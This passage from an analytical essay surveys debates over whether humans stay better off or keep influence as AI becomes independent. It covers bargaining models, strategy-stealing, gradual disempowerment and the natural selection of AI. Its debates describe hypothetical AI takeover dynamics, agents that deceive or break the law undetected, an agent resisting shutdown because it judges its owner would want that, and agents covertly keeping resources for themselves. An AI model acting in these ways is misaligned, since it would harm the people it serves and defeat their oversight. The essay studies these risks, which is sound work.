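While independence is below the limit, both sides would accept some splits that leave people better off than before AI. People may still not get such a split, because bargaining guarantees them only their disagreement point, which is what they would get if there were no deal.

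Suppose the AI depends on people completely, so its independence is zero, and a breakdown in bargaining would halve people's pre-AI payoff of 0.63. Their disagreement point is then about 0.32. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, people get about a quarter of all resources and a payoff of 0.92. As the AI's bargaining power approaches 1, people's share falls to 0.05, the minimum that keeps them working, and their payoff falls to 0.39. They accept this because it is better than 0.32, but they are much worse off than before AI, even though the AI could produce nothing without them. Similarly, a mine that is a town's only employer can pay wages just high enough to stop people from leaving, even though it would close without their labour.

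The less the AI needs people, the less bargaining power it takes to push them below the baseline. With the same numbers, the thresholds are:

| Independence of the AI | AI bargaining power above which people are worse off than before AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 |
| 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 or more | any |

Mohseni also traces one possible path along which AI becomes more independent and gains bargaining power. Resources on this path are three times as productive as before AI, so people need only a third of them. In principle, exchange could protect people until independence reached about 0.67, but it stops protecting them at about 0.34. Mohseni also tested 16,384 combinations of the model's parameters. A split that benefited both sides existed in 62 percent of cases, but the two sides agreed on one without help from alignment in only 37 percent. These percentages depend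 on the ranges Mohseni chose for the parameters, so they are not probabilities.

Thompson reaches a more hopeful conclusion from similar assumptions. His AI also cares nothing for people and is too strong for them to punish, but it takes less than it could, because people robbed of everything would produce less for it to take next year. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, the local AI skims only a little so that they don't leave. If they can't move, it taxes them. Suppose it could seize 100 units this year and 10 in every later year, or tax away 40 every year. Taxing is better for the AI if it values next year's output at more than two thirds of this year's, and Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be that patient.

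The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Thompson asks whether people avoid catastrophe, while Mohseni asks whether they are better off than before AI, and a heavily taxed population can avoid catastrophe without being better off. People get nothing in return for Thompson's tax, which leaves them just enough to go on producing. Mohseni's AI pays them the same amount when it has all the bargaining power.

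Thompson's last model gives people a different kind of leverage, but it also disappears as the AI becomes independent. People produce only enough for themselves, so there is little to steal, and they promise to make more if the AI pays in advance. The AI pays if it is patient enough. If trade is worth 50 to it and ignoring people is worth 25, it has to value later output at least 50% as much as present output. If the AI finds another way to get most of what it wants, so that ignoring people is worth 49, the minimum rises to 98%. If ignoring people is worth more than 50, no amount of patience is enough.

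Thompson argues in a footnote that a far stronger AI would still want what people make because of comparative advantage. Mohseni replies to this kind of argument that comparative advantage means people add something to the AI's output, but their position depends on adding more than the share they need to live as well as before.

### Rival AIs and rival suppliers

Competition among AI systems could protect people from an AI with strong bargaining power. Mohseni considers two or more AIs bidding to work with the human population when only one can. The winner gets full productivity, and the losers must work alone. Each AI therefore raises the share it offers people until winning is worth no more than losing, which happens when that share reaches 1 − independence. With an independence of 0.5, people get half of all resources, and the AI's bargaining power no longer reduces their share.

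With an independence of 0.95, however, the same auction gives people only 0.05, which is half of what they need. A hundred bidders would offer no more than two would, because none would offer more than people's help is worth. The bidding could also fail to happen if AIs that are copies of one model, or that one developer runs, bargain as a single party.

Suppliers can compete too, and that hurts people. When two regions can each provide the technicians an AI needs, it has to hire from only one of them. If one region asks for a good price, the other can gain by asking for slightly less. They undercut each other until the winner gets no more than its disagreement point. Mohseni proves that this happens however badly the AI needs the technicians, so even an AI with an independence of zero could pay them very little. The regions could avoid this by selling through a single union that neither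 would leave.

Thompson's plan to withhold production has the same weakness. His model treats humanity as one player, but in practice billions of people would have to refuse to produce for the AI, and any group that defected could sell to it while the others sold nothing.

Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls something the AI cannot buy elsewhere. In an example Mohseni computes, the AI has a capability of 100, and 5 percent of the population controls what it depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. Even with no alignment, this group stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence reaches 0.92. That is slightly above the 0.9 limit for humanity as a whole, because so few people need only a small part of the resources. Everyone else needs the AI to have an alignment of 0.81 when its independence is 0.5, and of 0.96 when its independence is 0.9.

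This result depends on the assumptions that everyone else has less bargaining power than the small group and would lose more in a conflict. If they had the same bargaining power as the group and stood to lose the same amount, they too would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5. The first assumption is reasonable, because an AI can replace one member of the public with another. The second seems plausible for people who do not own the power stations, though Mohseni does not derive it.

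The example matters for proposals to govern AI by controlling chips and data centres. Such control might preserve human leverage over AI for a long time, but the leverage would belong to the government or company holding the chips. Whether other people benefited would depend on how that government or company treated them.

### Unequal partners in nature

Mitochondria seem to be a counterexample to the idea that a strong partner drops a weak one, although their host cells control the partnership. They provide energy in the cells of animals, plants and fungi, and descend from bacteria that came to live inside another cell. Karnkowska and Hampl (2016), in *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, explain that the bacteria lost between 1,000 and 3,000 genes or passed them to the host's nucleus, which now encodes most of the proteins that mitochondria use.

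Some microbes that live with little oxygen have shrunken mitochondria that produce no energy. The microbes keep them because they still do another essential job, usually assembling the iron-sulphur clusters that many proteins need. Only one lineage is known to have lost its mitochondria altogether. *Monocercomonoides*, which lives in animal guts, acquired a bacterial system that assembles the clusters elsewhere in the cell, and its mitochondria disappeared. Novák, Treitli and colleagues (2023), in *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*, found that two related species also have none, and they trace all three cases to a single loss about 100 million years ago.

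Mohseni cites this microbe as evidence that a partner survives only while the host needs it. That is right, but such losses are rare, which is somewhat encouraging. A single irreplaceable job has been enough to preserve mitochondria in almost every lineage biologists have examined. One such job might protect people too, though it would be harder to keep, because companies that build AI look for substitutes on purpose, whereas a cell finds one only by accident. A human job that slowed down a whole economy would attract a great deal of their attention.

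Horses are a less reassuring comparison. According to Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, the United States had about 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915 but 3.1 million in 1960, after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. Mohseni mentions the decline but not the partial recovery that followed. An industry survey counted 9.2 million horses in 2003, most of them kept for companionship, sport or recreation.

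The horses' recovery fits the model well. Once horses were no longer useful, their numbers depended on how much people liked them, and alignment plays the same role for AI. People also controlled the recovery. According to Kilby, a federal agency keeps wild herds on public land below set limits, uses birth control on some animals and, since a change in the law in December 2004, has been able to sell those that nobody adopts. Humans in this position might be comfortable, but they would not be choosing the economy's goals.

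### How much the AI would have to care

Once an AI no longer depends on people at all and they cannot hurt it, everything it leaves them is a loss to its own goal. It will keep them above the baseline only if it cares about them enough that what it gains by giving them a little more outweighs what it gives up.

If the AI hands over a tiny extra share, its goal output falls at a rate equal to its capability, and it gives this loss a weight of 1 − alignment. The human payoff rises at the rate s × e^(−sx), which at the break-even share is s/e, or about 3.68 when s is 10. The AI gives this gain a weight equal to its alignment. An AI with all the bargaining power goes on giving past the break-even share only if the weighted gain is larger than the weighted loss at that point, which means that

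alignment > capability / (capability + s/e).

| Capability of the AI | Productivity of resources in human hands (s) | Alignment required |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.03 |

Weaker AI bargaining power would not help much. Mohseni proves a lower limit on the required alignment that applies to any method of dividing the resources. With s = 10, the limit is 0.61 at a capability of 10 and 0.994 at a capability of 1,000. These figures depend on the units in which the model measures the two payoffs, so an alignment of 0.996 does not mean that an AI shares 99.6 percent of people's values. But whatever the units, the required alignment approaches 1 if capability keeps growing and s does not.

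The bottom half of the table supports a common reason for optimism, that growth will make it easy to provide for people. If AI raises the productivity of human-held resources as fast as its own capability grows, the requirement stays at 0.73. If it raises their productivity much faster, a very slight concern for people is enough, because people benefit so much from each unit the AI gives up.

However, an AI would still need some concern for people to spare them. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2024) considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To let sunlight reach the Earth, it would have to give up about 0.000000045 percent of its income. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it but would still say no. The comparison counts against the claim that an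 AI would spare people simply because it would lose so little by doing so. It is weaker against the claim that an AI that cares a little would spare them, since people do give small sums to causes they care about only slightly.

The outcome then depends on whether human needs shrink as fast as the AI's uses for resources grow. Technology can reduce the land, food and energy that a person needs, but only up to a point. The growth in the AI's uses depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as AI becomes more capable, the value to it of an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to the unit's value to people at the break-even share.

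The usual argument for this premise is that more money, energy and computing power help with almost any open-ended goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out how much of that is provable. If a system gains new options and keeps all its old ones at no extra cost, the best result it could achieve cannot get worse. But that result may not improve either, and real resources cost something to obtain and use. An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more ore, but one that wants only to prove a single theorem has no use for more resources once it has enough computing power for the proof. Resources are therefore useful for some goals in some environments. The premise also claims that they keep getting more useful as an AI becomes more capable.

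To see how much the result depends on the premise that the value of the AI's goal grows with its capability, Mohseni ran the same 16,384 cases with and without it. About 42 percent of the cases required an alignment of 0.9 or more with the premise, and none did without it. In the cases where independence, bargaining power and people's losses from conflict were all high, removing the premise lowered the typical requirement from 0.98 to 0.51. People without leverage would still need an AI that cared about them, but its alignment could be far from perfect.

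This makes satiable goals a practical target for AI developers. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value each additional unit of resources less than the last, so that they would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. A misaligned system trained this way would often prefer a reliable modest payment to a rebellion that might fail. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* similarly proposes giving AI systems what they want when doing so takes few resources, so that they can concentrate on useful work.

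Both proposals look most useful while people still have some leverage. Risk aversion would not deter an AI from a rebellion that is certain to succeed. By Mohseni's calculation, diminishing returns keep the required alignment below 1 only if they are strong enough to offset the growth in capability. Developers would also have to instil this attitude in systems whose values they cannot yet reliably set, although a limited appetite may be easier to teach than a detailed concern for human welfare.

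An AI that seems to care enough about people may still care about the wrong thing, because training can teach it to value a measurable stand-in for their wellbeing, such as reported satisfaction. If half of the stand-in reflects people's real payoff and the other half stays fixed whatever happens to them, an AI with an alignment of 0.9 behaves like one with an alignment of 0.82. People who also want to be able to correct the AI need it to be somewhat aligned even if its goals can be fully satisfied.

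### An AI that leaves people alone

An AI that no longer needs people might ignore them. Matthew Barnett (2024) argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that as people become less important to the economy, harming them becomes easier for AI systems but less worthwhile. Hunter-gatherers, for example, almost never get in the way of modern people's plans, so hardly anyone has a reason to act against them. They would be a problem only if they ran the major governments.

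Mohseni accepts that people could lose some of what they have if bargaining breaks down. If the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from them, they lose nothing and keep their 0.63. If they lose half of it, they end up with 0.32. An AI that wants land and energy can reduce what people have without attacking them, just by outbidding them for those resources.

Barnett recognises the danger of this kind of incidental harm, and mentions the wild animals that people kill when they clear forests. He expects people to fare better than the animals, partly because people can negotiate agreements. He also suggests that today's AI systems might support norms that protect weaker agents, because more advanced systems will one day overtake today's. People might also enhance themselves to keep up, he suggests.

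Being able to negotiate does not give people anything to offer, though, and a norm that protects the weak helps an AI only if its stronger successors also keep it. In the comments under Barnett's essay, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes similarly argues that most people follow norms because they want to fit in, and that nobody should assume AI systems without this motive will do the same. Their rules would need enforcers powerful enough to punish anyone who breaks them, including other enforcers.

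Byrnes also objects to the idea that rational parties will negotiate because war is wasteful. He argues that AI systems could threaten people with war and demand payment to call it off. As the AIs had less to lose from war and people had less to give, the AIs would demand more, until people got only a painless death from the deal. Barnett replied that people would probably still be better off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much extra value, though he acknowledged he had not fully defended this view.

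The additional value does not guarantee people the comfortable retirement Barnett describes. In Mohseni's model, resources can become ten times as productive in human hands and people can still end up with half of their former payoff, because they would need a share of only about 0.04 to reach a payoff of 0.32. A comfortable retirement is possible in the model, but only if the AI cares about people or has little use for their land and energy.

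## Whether people with loyal AI agents can keep their share of influence

Suppose developers learn to make AI agents loyal, so that each person has an agent that shares their goals. People would then need no leverage over their own agents, but those agents would still have to compete with AI systems that have their own goals. For example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might hold 1 percent of the world's resources, while people and their agents hold the other 99 percent. The main argument for optimism is that people could keep roughly 99 percent, because their agents could copy whatever the paperclip AI did.

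### How a majority can copy a minority

Jessica Taylor worked out the mathematics in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and the players then divide one unit of a prize, such as influence over the future. Their shares depend on everyone's actions and perhaps on a fact about the world that nobody knows yet. The game is symmetric if the players' identities don't matter, so two players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

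Suppose a hundred equally powerful players compete for a prize. One is the paperclip AI, and the other 99 belong to people. If those 99 choose their actions the way the AI does, no player has an advantage, so each can expect a hundredth of the prize, and people as a group can expect 99 percent. To copy the AI, people need to know how it makes its choices, but not why those choices are good.

The same reasoning works for any whole number k when the majority is at least k times as large as the minority. The majority forms k groups that each copy the minority, so the minority can expect at most 1/(k + 1) of the prize. Any players left out of these groups may get nothing. A coalition with 60 percent of the players can form only one full copy of the other 40 percent, so Taylor's theorem guarantees it only half of the prize.

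A commenter under Taylor's post pointed out that no better guarantee is possible. Suppose five players each start with a dollar and pick red or blue. Everyone who picked the more popular colour puts their dollar into a pot, and those who picked the other colour share it. If two allies pick different colours, the other three do best by splitting two and one, but their combined money still falls from $3 to $2.50. This kind of loss is small when the minority is tiny, but people who held only 60 percent of the world's resources could not count on keeping that share.

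A minority has no comparable guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, only the players who chose the most popular action share the prize. If a majority secretly picks one action at random from a long list, hardly anyone outside it will guess that action and get a share. The guarantee therefore holds only while people and their loyal agents have most of the resources.

Christiano called the premise behind this argument the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain as much flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources and power that people can decide how to use later, which they need because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. The name comes from proofs that the second player in games such as noughts and crosses cannot have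 a winning strategy, because the first player could steal it.

Copying an AI's strategy works best when the strategy is to gather resources. If the paperclip AI gets rich by building solar plants, a family's agent can build solar plants too and put the money in the family's account. The two agents need to behave differently only at the end, when one makes paperclips and the other pays for a cello. People can also copy an AI that does business mainly with systems that share its goal, but only if their own values are at least as common as that goal.

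Other strategies depend on where an agent is or on the rules it operates under. Taylor notes that the best way to gather resources varies with circumstances such as location, so an agent would have to copy its rival's method of turning circumstances into a plan, and it isn't obvious how to do that. Christiano imagines a parliament with obscure rules, where a clever manoeuvre favours one set of values and people with other values can't copy it. People would then have to keep the option of setting up a different parliament.

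Christiano considers the assumption a good enough approximation to start from while looking for ways it could fail, though he does not think it is strictly true. He notes that a large human majority would not have to rely on copying, because it could stop a minority from doing something harmful.

### Eleven ways copying could fail

Christiano lists eleven possible failures and judges how serious each one is. He thinks the most important is that developers might learn to build capable AI but not aligned AI. If every capable AI ended up trying to make paperclips, for example, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips.

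Institutions can also develop goals of their own. Large organisations might work best when they pursue short-term measures, for instance, which would favour those measures over what people actually want. Christiano considers this a real but smaller problem, since companies still use most of their influence to pay wages and dividends to people. Values also change between generations. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the twenty-first century had no good way to make his descendants share them. This is the most obvious way that copying has failed in the past, but Christiano worries about it perhaps a tenth as much as about other changes in values. He is inclined to trust later generations, and in 2019 he thought machines might well make most decisions within 60 years, which would make handing over to a new generation optional.

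People are also physically fragile. A paperclip AI could threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on, and a loyal agent would have to protect its owner from both. The agent needs its owner alive partly because it can follow the instruction "do what this human wants" only if it can consult the human. Machines have weak points too, such as the complex infrastructure they run on, so physical vulnerability could favour either side. In the worst case, agents could store people safely and revive them later. Christiano thinks that would work but will almost certainly not be necessary.

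A rival could also change what the owner wants without harming her. If the mother in the household comes to believe her savings belong in a paperclip fund, her loyal agent will move them there. Christiano thinks this could become a huge liability, because the defence is to avoid talking to almost anyone, which most people would hate. Some values, such as "maximize the complexity of the universe", may also be easier to spread than subtler ones, and people with subtler values could not copy that success. He ranks this problem above the dangers of fragility because it matters even before powerful AI exists.

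Threats are hard to copy. Suppose 1 percent of agents say they will destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99 percent gain nothing by making the same threat, because half is less than they already have. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is but can imagine it being "a big deal". He is less worried about agents that would use dangerous technology because they don't mind risking extinction. He thinks someone trying to kill everyone would be much more likely to succeed than someone who might do it by accident, though he adds that this depends on the technology and could change.

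Coordination could favour machines too. An AI whose goal fits in a formula can strike an exact compromise with other such AIs, and together they might form one very efficient coalition. People who are still working out what they want might not be able to form 99 coalitions to match it. Christiano expects this to be manageable. People could pool their resources and hold a lottery for control of them, divide up what they produce jointly, or let members vote to block certain uses. He also lists the possibility that much of a civilisation's influence runs through computer simulations, but he sees no particular reason why that would stop copying from working.

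Finally, people can lose influence because they want to spend money now. Suppose the paperclip AI devotes its entire 1 percent of resources to long-term influence, while people devote only a tenth of their 99 percent. The AI is then using 1 percent against people's 9.9 percent, which gives it about 9 percent of the influence (Christiano rounds this to 10).

Christiano calls this a one-time advantage and suggests that a majority could take it back, for example by taxing savers. The advantage arises only once if people set aside a tenth of their wealth and leave it untouched, because that part can grow as fast as the AI's wealth. But if they consume some of their returns every year, their share keeps falling, as in the earlier calculation of ownership drift. People may also refuse to acquire resources in ways they find wrong. Christiano thinks a strong enough refusal would probably break the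 assumption unless the majority agreed to suppress anyone with fewer scruples. On balance, he expects these effects to be small but isn't confident, and he gives no calculations for his estimates apart from the one for the 1 percent.

### Obeying people and beating rivals

Suppose a mother tells her AI agent to keep all her family's savings in a local bank, while a rival AI invests in robot factories and earns ten times as much. The family falls behind if her agent obeys, but if it overrules her for her own good, she has lost control of it.

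Wei Dai, whom Christiano credits with two of the eleven failures, considers this a fundamental problem. In the comments under Christiano's essay, Dai argues that people make many mistakes compared with an ideal strategist, and that an agent which respects its user's short-term wishes will repeat those mistakes, which unaligned AIs can exploit. One such mistake is failing to understand a complicated strategy, so an agent that does only what its user understands cannot copy a superhuman rival. Dai thinks that without a detailed account of how an agent could both defer to its user and compete, nobody should assume by default that copying will succeed.

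Christiano replied that he has broader wishes in mind than "start a car company". The user tells the agent to make money and keep her in control of the company and its profits, or to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". The agent can then use strategies she would never have thought of.

Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writings described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An agent that serves only narrow wishes looks safe but would lose to rivals, and one that serves broad enough wishes to compete is harder to call safe. Dai suspected that Christiano meant narrow wishes when arguing that agents would be safe and broad ones when arguing that they could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow versions are steps in training, and that the agent people use would learn from an even smarter AI,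 whose judgement about which resources are worth having would reflect everything that unaligned AIs know.

He also explained that he uses "a user's preferences" to mean what she would want after careful reflection. A user may be unable to tell whether she is still in control, so an agent trying to keep her in control cannot rely on her impression. Dai worried that an agent might conclude that she would, on reflection, want it to keep running, and then resist when she tried to switch it off. Christiano thinks that if a well-calibrated agent that understands people well declines correction, it should be right on average.

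This answers the worry about competitiveness better than the worry about control. An agent with broad instructions could probably keep up with its rivals and protect the family's income. But the family's control over the agent's goals would depend on the agent's opinion of what they would want if they thought harder, and they would have little way to check that opinion. If it were slightly wrong, the agent could compete very well while pursuing goals the family does not have.

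Christiano acknowledged that even if developers knew how to align AI, some people might hand their resources to an unaligned system because it seemed like a good idea at the time. That is worse than dropping out of the competition, because the unaligned system gains their share.

### Wasteful races and values that cannot keep up

In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that people often conflate. In the first, competition leaves every competitor worse off than necessary. Two countries may build huge arsenals because each fears the other, although both would rather spend the money on something else. Rivals racing to settle space may use up enormous resources to arrive first, although all of them would prefer to go more slowly. Since all the competitors want to avoid this outcome, they can solve the problem by coordinating, if they can make commitments that the others believe.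 Carlsmith admits this is hard, but he is optimistic about avoiding many such races, and there is some hope that better technology will make coordination easier.

The other problem is that some values put their holders at a disadvantage, and coordination may not help. The paperclip AI is a fairly easy rival in this respect. It wants to save matter for paperclips just as people want to save it for gardens and cellos, so people can copy its methods, and both sides gain by agreeing to avoid waste.

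Carlsmith contrasts it with what he calls "locust-like" value systems. Agents with these values want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such an agent might reach a galaxy and burn most of it to travel to the next one 1 percent faster. People could keep up only by doing the same, which would leave them nothing for the things they care about. The agent would have no reason to agree that both sides should burn less, because it wants to burn resources. It would also enjoy building weapons, so it would have no reason to sign an arms treaty.

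This may be less of a threat than it sounds. Burning a galaxy might not make settlers much faster, though that depends on physics that Carlsmith says is outside his expertise. Some people expect defenders in space to have a large advantage, which could let slower settlers hold what they already had, but Carlsmith is surprised by how confident these people are. He also doubts that competitors can be ranked from weak to strong, since whether a shark beats a gorilla depends on whether they fight in water or on land.

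People with less extreme values, such as a refusal to lie or steal, can also be at a disadvantage in competition. The most effective strategy might involve exploitation or tyranny, which some people would reject even if it made them rich. Free societies have done well over the last hundred years, but Carlsmith considers a century of history weak evidence about the full range of possible political strategies.

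An agent may also gain an advantage by not caring what its successors value. In the discussion of the gradual disempowerment paper, one participant imagined an obedient agent offering to build a successor that would beat the competition but had only a 90 percent chance of being loyal. An owner about to lose everything might accept. If the owner accepted ten such offers, the chance that every successor was loyal would be about 35 percent. A system that wanted only to have powerful descendants, whatever they valued, could accept every offer without losing anything it cared about.

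Carlsmith is not sure that a world of locust-like systems would be worthless, and he regrets using the word "locust" because it suggests pests. These systems would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep becoming more intelligent. If any sufficiently sophisticated mind that can model itself is conscious, such a world could contain a great deal of consciousness. It might also be varied, like an ecosystem in which strategies keep changing. Love and friendship might survive as forms of cooperation, though he points out that cooperation for advantage gives nobody a reason to be kind to the weak. He is more doubtful that pleasure would survive.

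His main concern is that these good things might go along with power only until competition becomes intense. Two traits can occur together for a long time and then separate once there is strong selection for only one of them. He also expects wars to continue in such a world. He compares it to nature today, which some people love and others find appalling. Since unlimited competition could plausibly turn out very badly, he thinks the best futures would involve restricting it, despite the dangers of giving anyone the power to do so.

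### An AI representative for every owner

In *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the original paper on gradual disempowerment, lists strategy-stealing among the most prominent objections to that paper and likens the strategy to investing in index funds. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, developed the objection in replies to the paper. It assumes that people start out owning the capital and that AI makes faithful, detailed representation very cheap. If every owner has a highly capable agent, people who save their capital should expect to keep roughly their initial share, without needing to coordinate.

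Greenblatt adds that shareholders, board members and politicians would ask their AI advisers whether a proposed change would take away their power, and that most would refuse, out of self-interest, if it would. He expects competition to waste some resources but sees no reason why this would shift power from humans to machines. Even if runaway industry boiled the oceans, he thinks people could survive at modest cost, for instance by becoming digital minds.

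He also estimates that feeding everyone costs about 1 percent of what the world now produces, and that this fraction would shrink as the economy grew. Another participant objected that keeping people as comfortable as they are today would take closer to 100 percent of current output. As with a basic income, the difference between these two standards of living matters most before the economy has grown.

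Greenblatt argues only that some humans would keep control, and he accepts that power among them could be extremely unequal. His claim would still be true if three people owned everything and most families lived on whatever those three chose to give them.

Duvenaud called this an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed, and accepted that loyal agents might be enough. He doubts whether people could coordinate to avoid a race that hurts everyone. They may be fine if coordinating is easy, but if it is hard, they may enter the race "with eyes wide open". He asks whether several small states in an arms race could stop it if each had a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a treaty, or they might compete to be the first to commit to demands they could not withdraw. A state with a weaker diplomat might reject any complicated deal, fearing that it would eventually lose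 power under it. Duvenaud thinks the outcome depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together, and he says he is not certain which will happen.

Duvenaud also compares people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely take their side, but the representatives create only a small part of the city's wealth. Companies and governments keep bidding for the forest or taxing it, and even monkeys with index funds eventually sell their land and go broke paying rent. The comparison assumes much of what it is meant to show, because the monkeys never owned the city, whereas people would start out owning nearly all of the companies bidding for the forest. The comparison fits better if AI systems come to own a large part of the economy themselves.

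Loyal advisers help only people who listen to them. Steven Byrnes argues that an AI built to satisfy someone's preferences will not make that person wise. If half of the relevant leaders let their agents negotiate an end to a race and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues. Another participant replied that people who ignored good advice would lose influence, while those who took it would keep theirs. The loss could be perhaps a hundredfold if only 1 percent listened, but it would happen only once. This reply holds for ordinary investment, where a careful family doesn't need its neighbours to be careful, but not for treaties, where those who refuse can spoil the result for everyone.

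The critics and Greenblatt also disagreed about a case with two rival teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to become as powerful as possible. Team B gives the same instruction but insists that its human members stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, the critics expected it to be A, with its humans no longer in control. Greenblatt replied that if the AI is truly aligned, B's system can seek power exactly as A's does and ask its humans later what to do with what it gains, so B would have an almost even chance of surviving.

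He also worked through a case in which alignment still takes effort. Suppose B's head start is equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead, and B pauses for a month to work on alignment, with a 50 percent chance of success. B finishes first only if it began more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. Its chance of winning with a loyal AI is therefore 2/6 × 1/2, or about 17 percent, a third of its original 50 percent chance of winning. Even in his own example, a one-month delay hurts B badly if the winner takes everything. If both teams can survive, B loses only some of its share. Greenblatt thinks the main disagreement is whether B would have to accept such a loss once or repeatedly.

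People with weaker agents than their rivals could also keep losing out. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for a week, each with a budget of $100. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In a parallel experiment that it kept secret from the participants, Anthropic varied which model represented them, and those with Claude Opus 4.5 got better outcomes than those with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, people with the weaker agents didn't realise they were losing out. The stakes were small, and all the traders worked for one company. But Greenblatt's argument depends on owners having agents about as good as their rivals', and people who can't tell that they are losing have no reason to replace theirs.

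## Whether competition favours AI systems that keep more for themselves

Developers and users copy AI systems all the time, alter some of the copies and retire others. Serving people uses resources, so an altered copy that pays its owner less can grow faster than the original if nobody notices. An owner who cannot tell that an agent serves her badly will keep running it and may copy it.

Suppose ordinary agents leave a tenth of their resources to people, one agent in a million has been altered to leave nothing, and the size of each line's next generation is proportional to what the line kept. The altered line would make up half of all agents after about 131 generations. That is more than a century if a generation lasts a year, but less than a week if it lasts an hour.

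### Natural selection or breeding

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the best-known version of this argument. It starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more offspring. AI systems seem to meet all three, because companies use many different models, developers build new ones from old ones, and users copy the models that work best.

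Hendrycks then argues that the traits that win will often be bad for people. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and can also break the law when nobody is looking, so it will generally earn more. An agent can also gain by deceiving people, or by becoming so deeply involved in a power grid or a bank that nobody dares to switch it off. Firms that check every decision fall behind firms that don't, so people gradually stop checking. In this account, it isn't enough for some developers to build altruistic AI, because others will build less altruistic systems that outcompete it.

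In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, and many breeds became meek and obedient. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and so far people have controlled it for AI systems by deciding which models to develop and release.

Competition between companies does not have to change this. Airlines compete partly on safety, and flying has become much safer. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can fail in many more ways than an aircraft and that engineers understand it less well, but they point out that early breeders produced docile animals without knowing anything about DNA. They also warn that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed them for lethality. They agree with Hendrycks that the danger would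 be grave if AI systems were to "go feral" and copy themselves without human supervision.

The comparison with breeding fits today's AI industry better than it fits a power-sharing arrangement, in which AI agents would do most of the work of designing, testing and choosing their successors. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection would still not be blind, because intelligent systems would direct it with foresight. But breeders select for what they want, so an AI's foresight helps people only if the AI already wants what people want.

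In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels also objected that people breed farm animals for traits such as milk yield, which do not affect how easy the animals are to control, but select AI for intelligence, which does. Boudry quotes them in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and replies that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about agents that handle money, since a chess program can only play chess.

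They also argue that when anyone can download and alter a model, its evolution looks more like that of a wild species than a domesticated one. Boudry answers that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without central control, and that breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce one selfish type. However, people with very different tastes might all prefer an agent that earns more.

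The two sides disagree mainly about how close AI is to evolving without human control. For example, they differ over the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves. Müller and his co-authors think it is moving slowly towards an open ecosystem. Boudry considers it breeding, because people chose the coding tests that decide which agents produce offspring. In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious damage. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh add that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeding and ecology until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds.

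### What a market does to machines that copy themselves

Buyers select AI systems too, and economists usually expect prices to deter bad products. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) find that prices do this reliably only if buyers can see exactly what they are buying.

In the model, each firm owns one machine and decides how much electricity to give it. The machine's software determines how much of the output goes into new machines and how much into goods for people. A machine lasts one round and copies its software into every machine it builds. The total supply of electricity is fixed.

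Suppose 100 machines share 100 units of electricity and each produces 2 units of output. A well-designed machine uses 1 unit to replace itself and 1 to make goods, so people get 100 units of goods in total. A copying error creates a machine that uses 1.1 units to make copies of itself and only 0.9 to make goods.

If buyers can read the software, they can refuse to pay anything for the faulty machine's copies. If they do, its owner earns only the 0.9 units of goods, less than the 1 unit the electricity costs, and so leaves the machine unplugged. The efficient economy is then evolutionarily stable. But transparency doesn't guarantee this result, because the economy is also in equilibrium if all machines sell for the same price. Owners then run the faulty machine like any other, and it spreads.

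If buyers cannot tell machines apart, they must pay the same price for all of them. The faulty line grows by 10 percent a round until a line that keeps even more for itself displaces it. As machines multiply, each gets less electricity, until it has only enough to replace itself. In the example, this could happen when 300 machines share the electricity. People then get nothing, and this is the only stable equilibrium.

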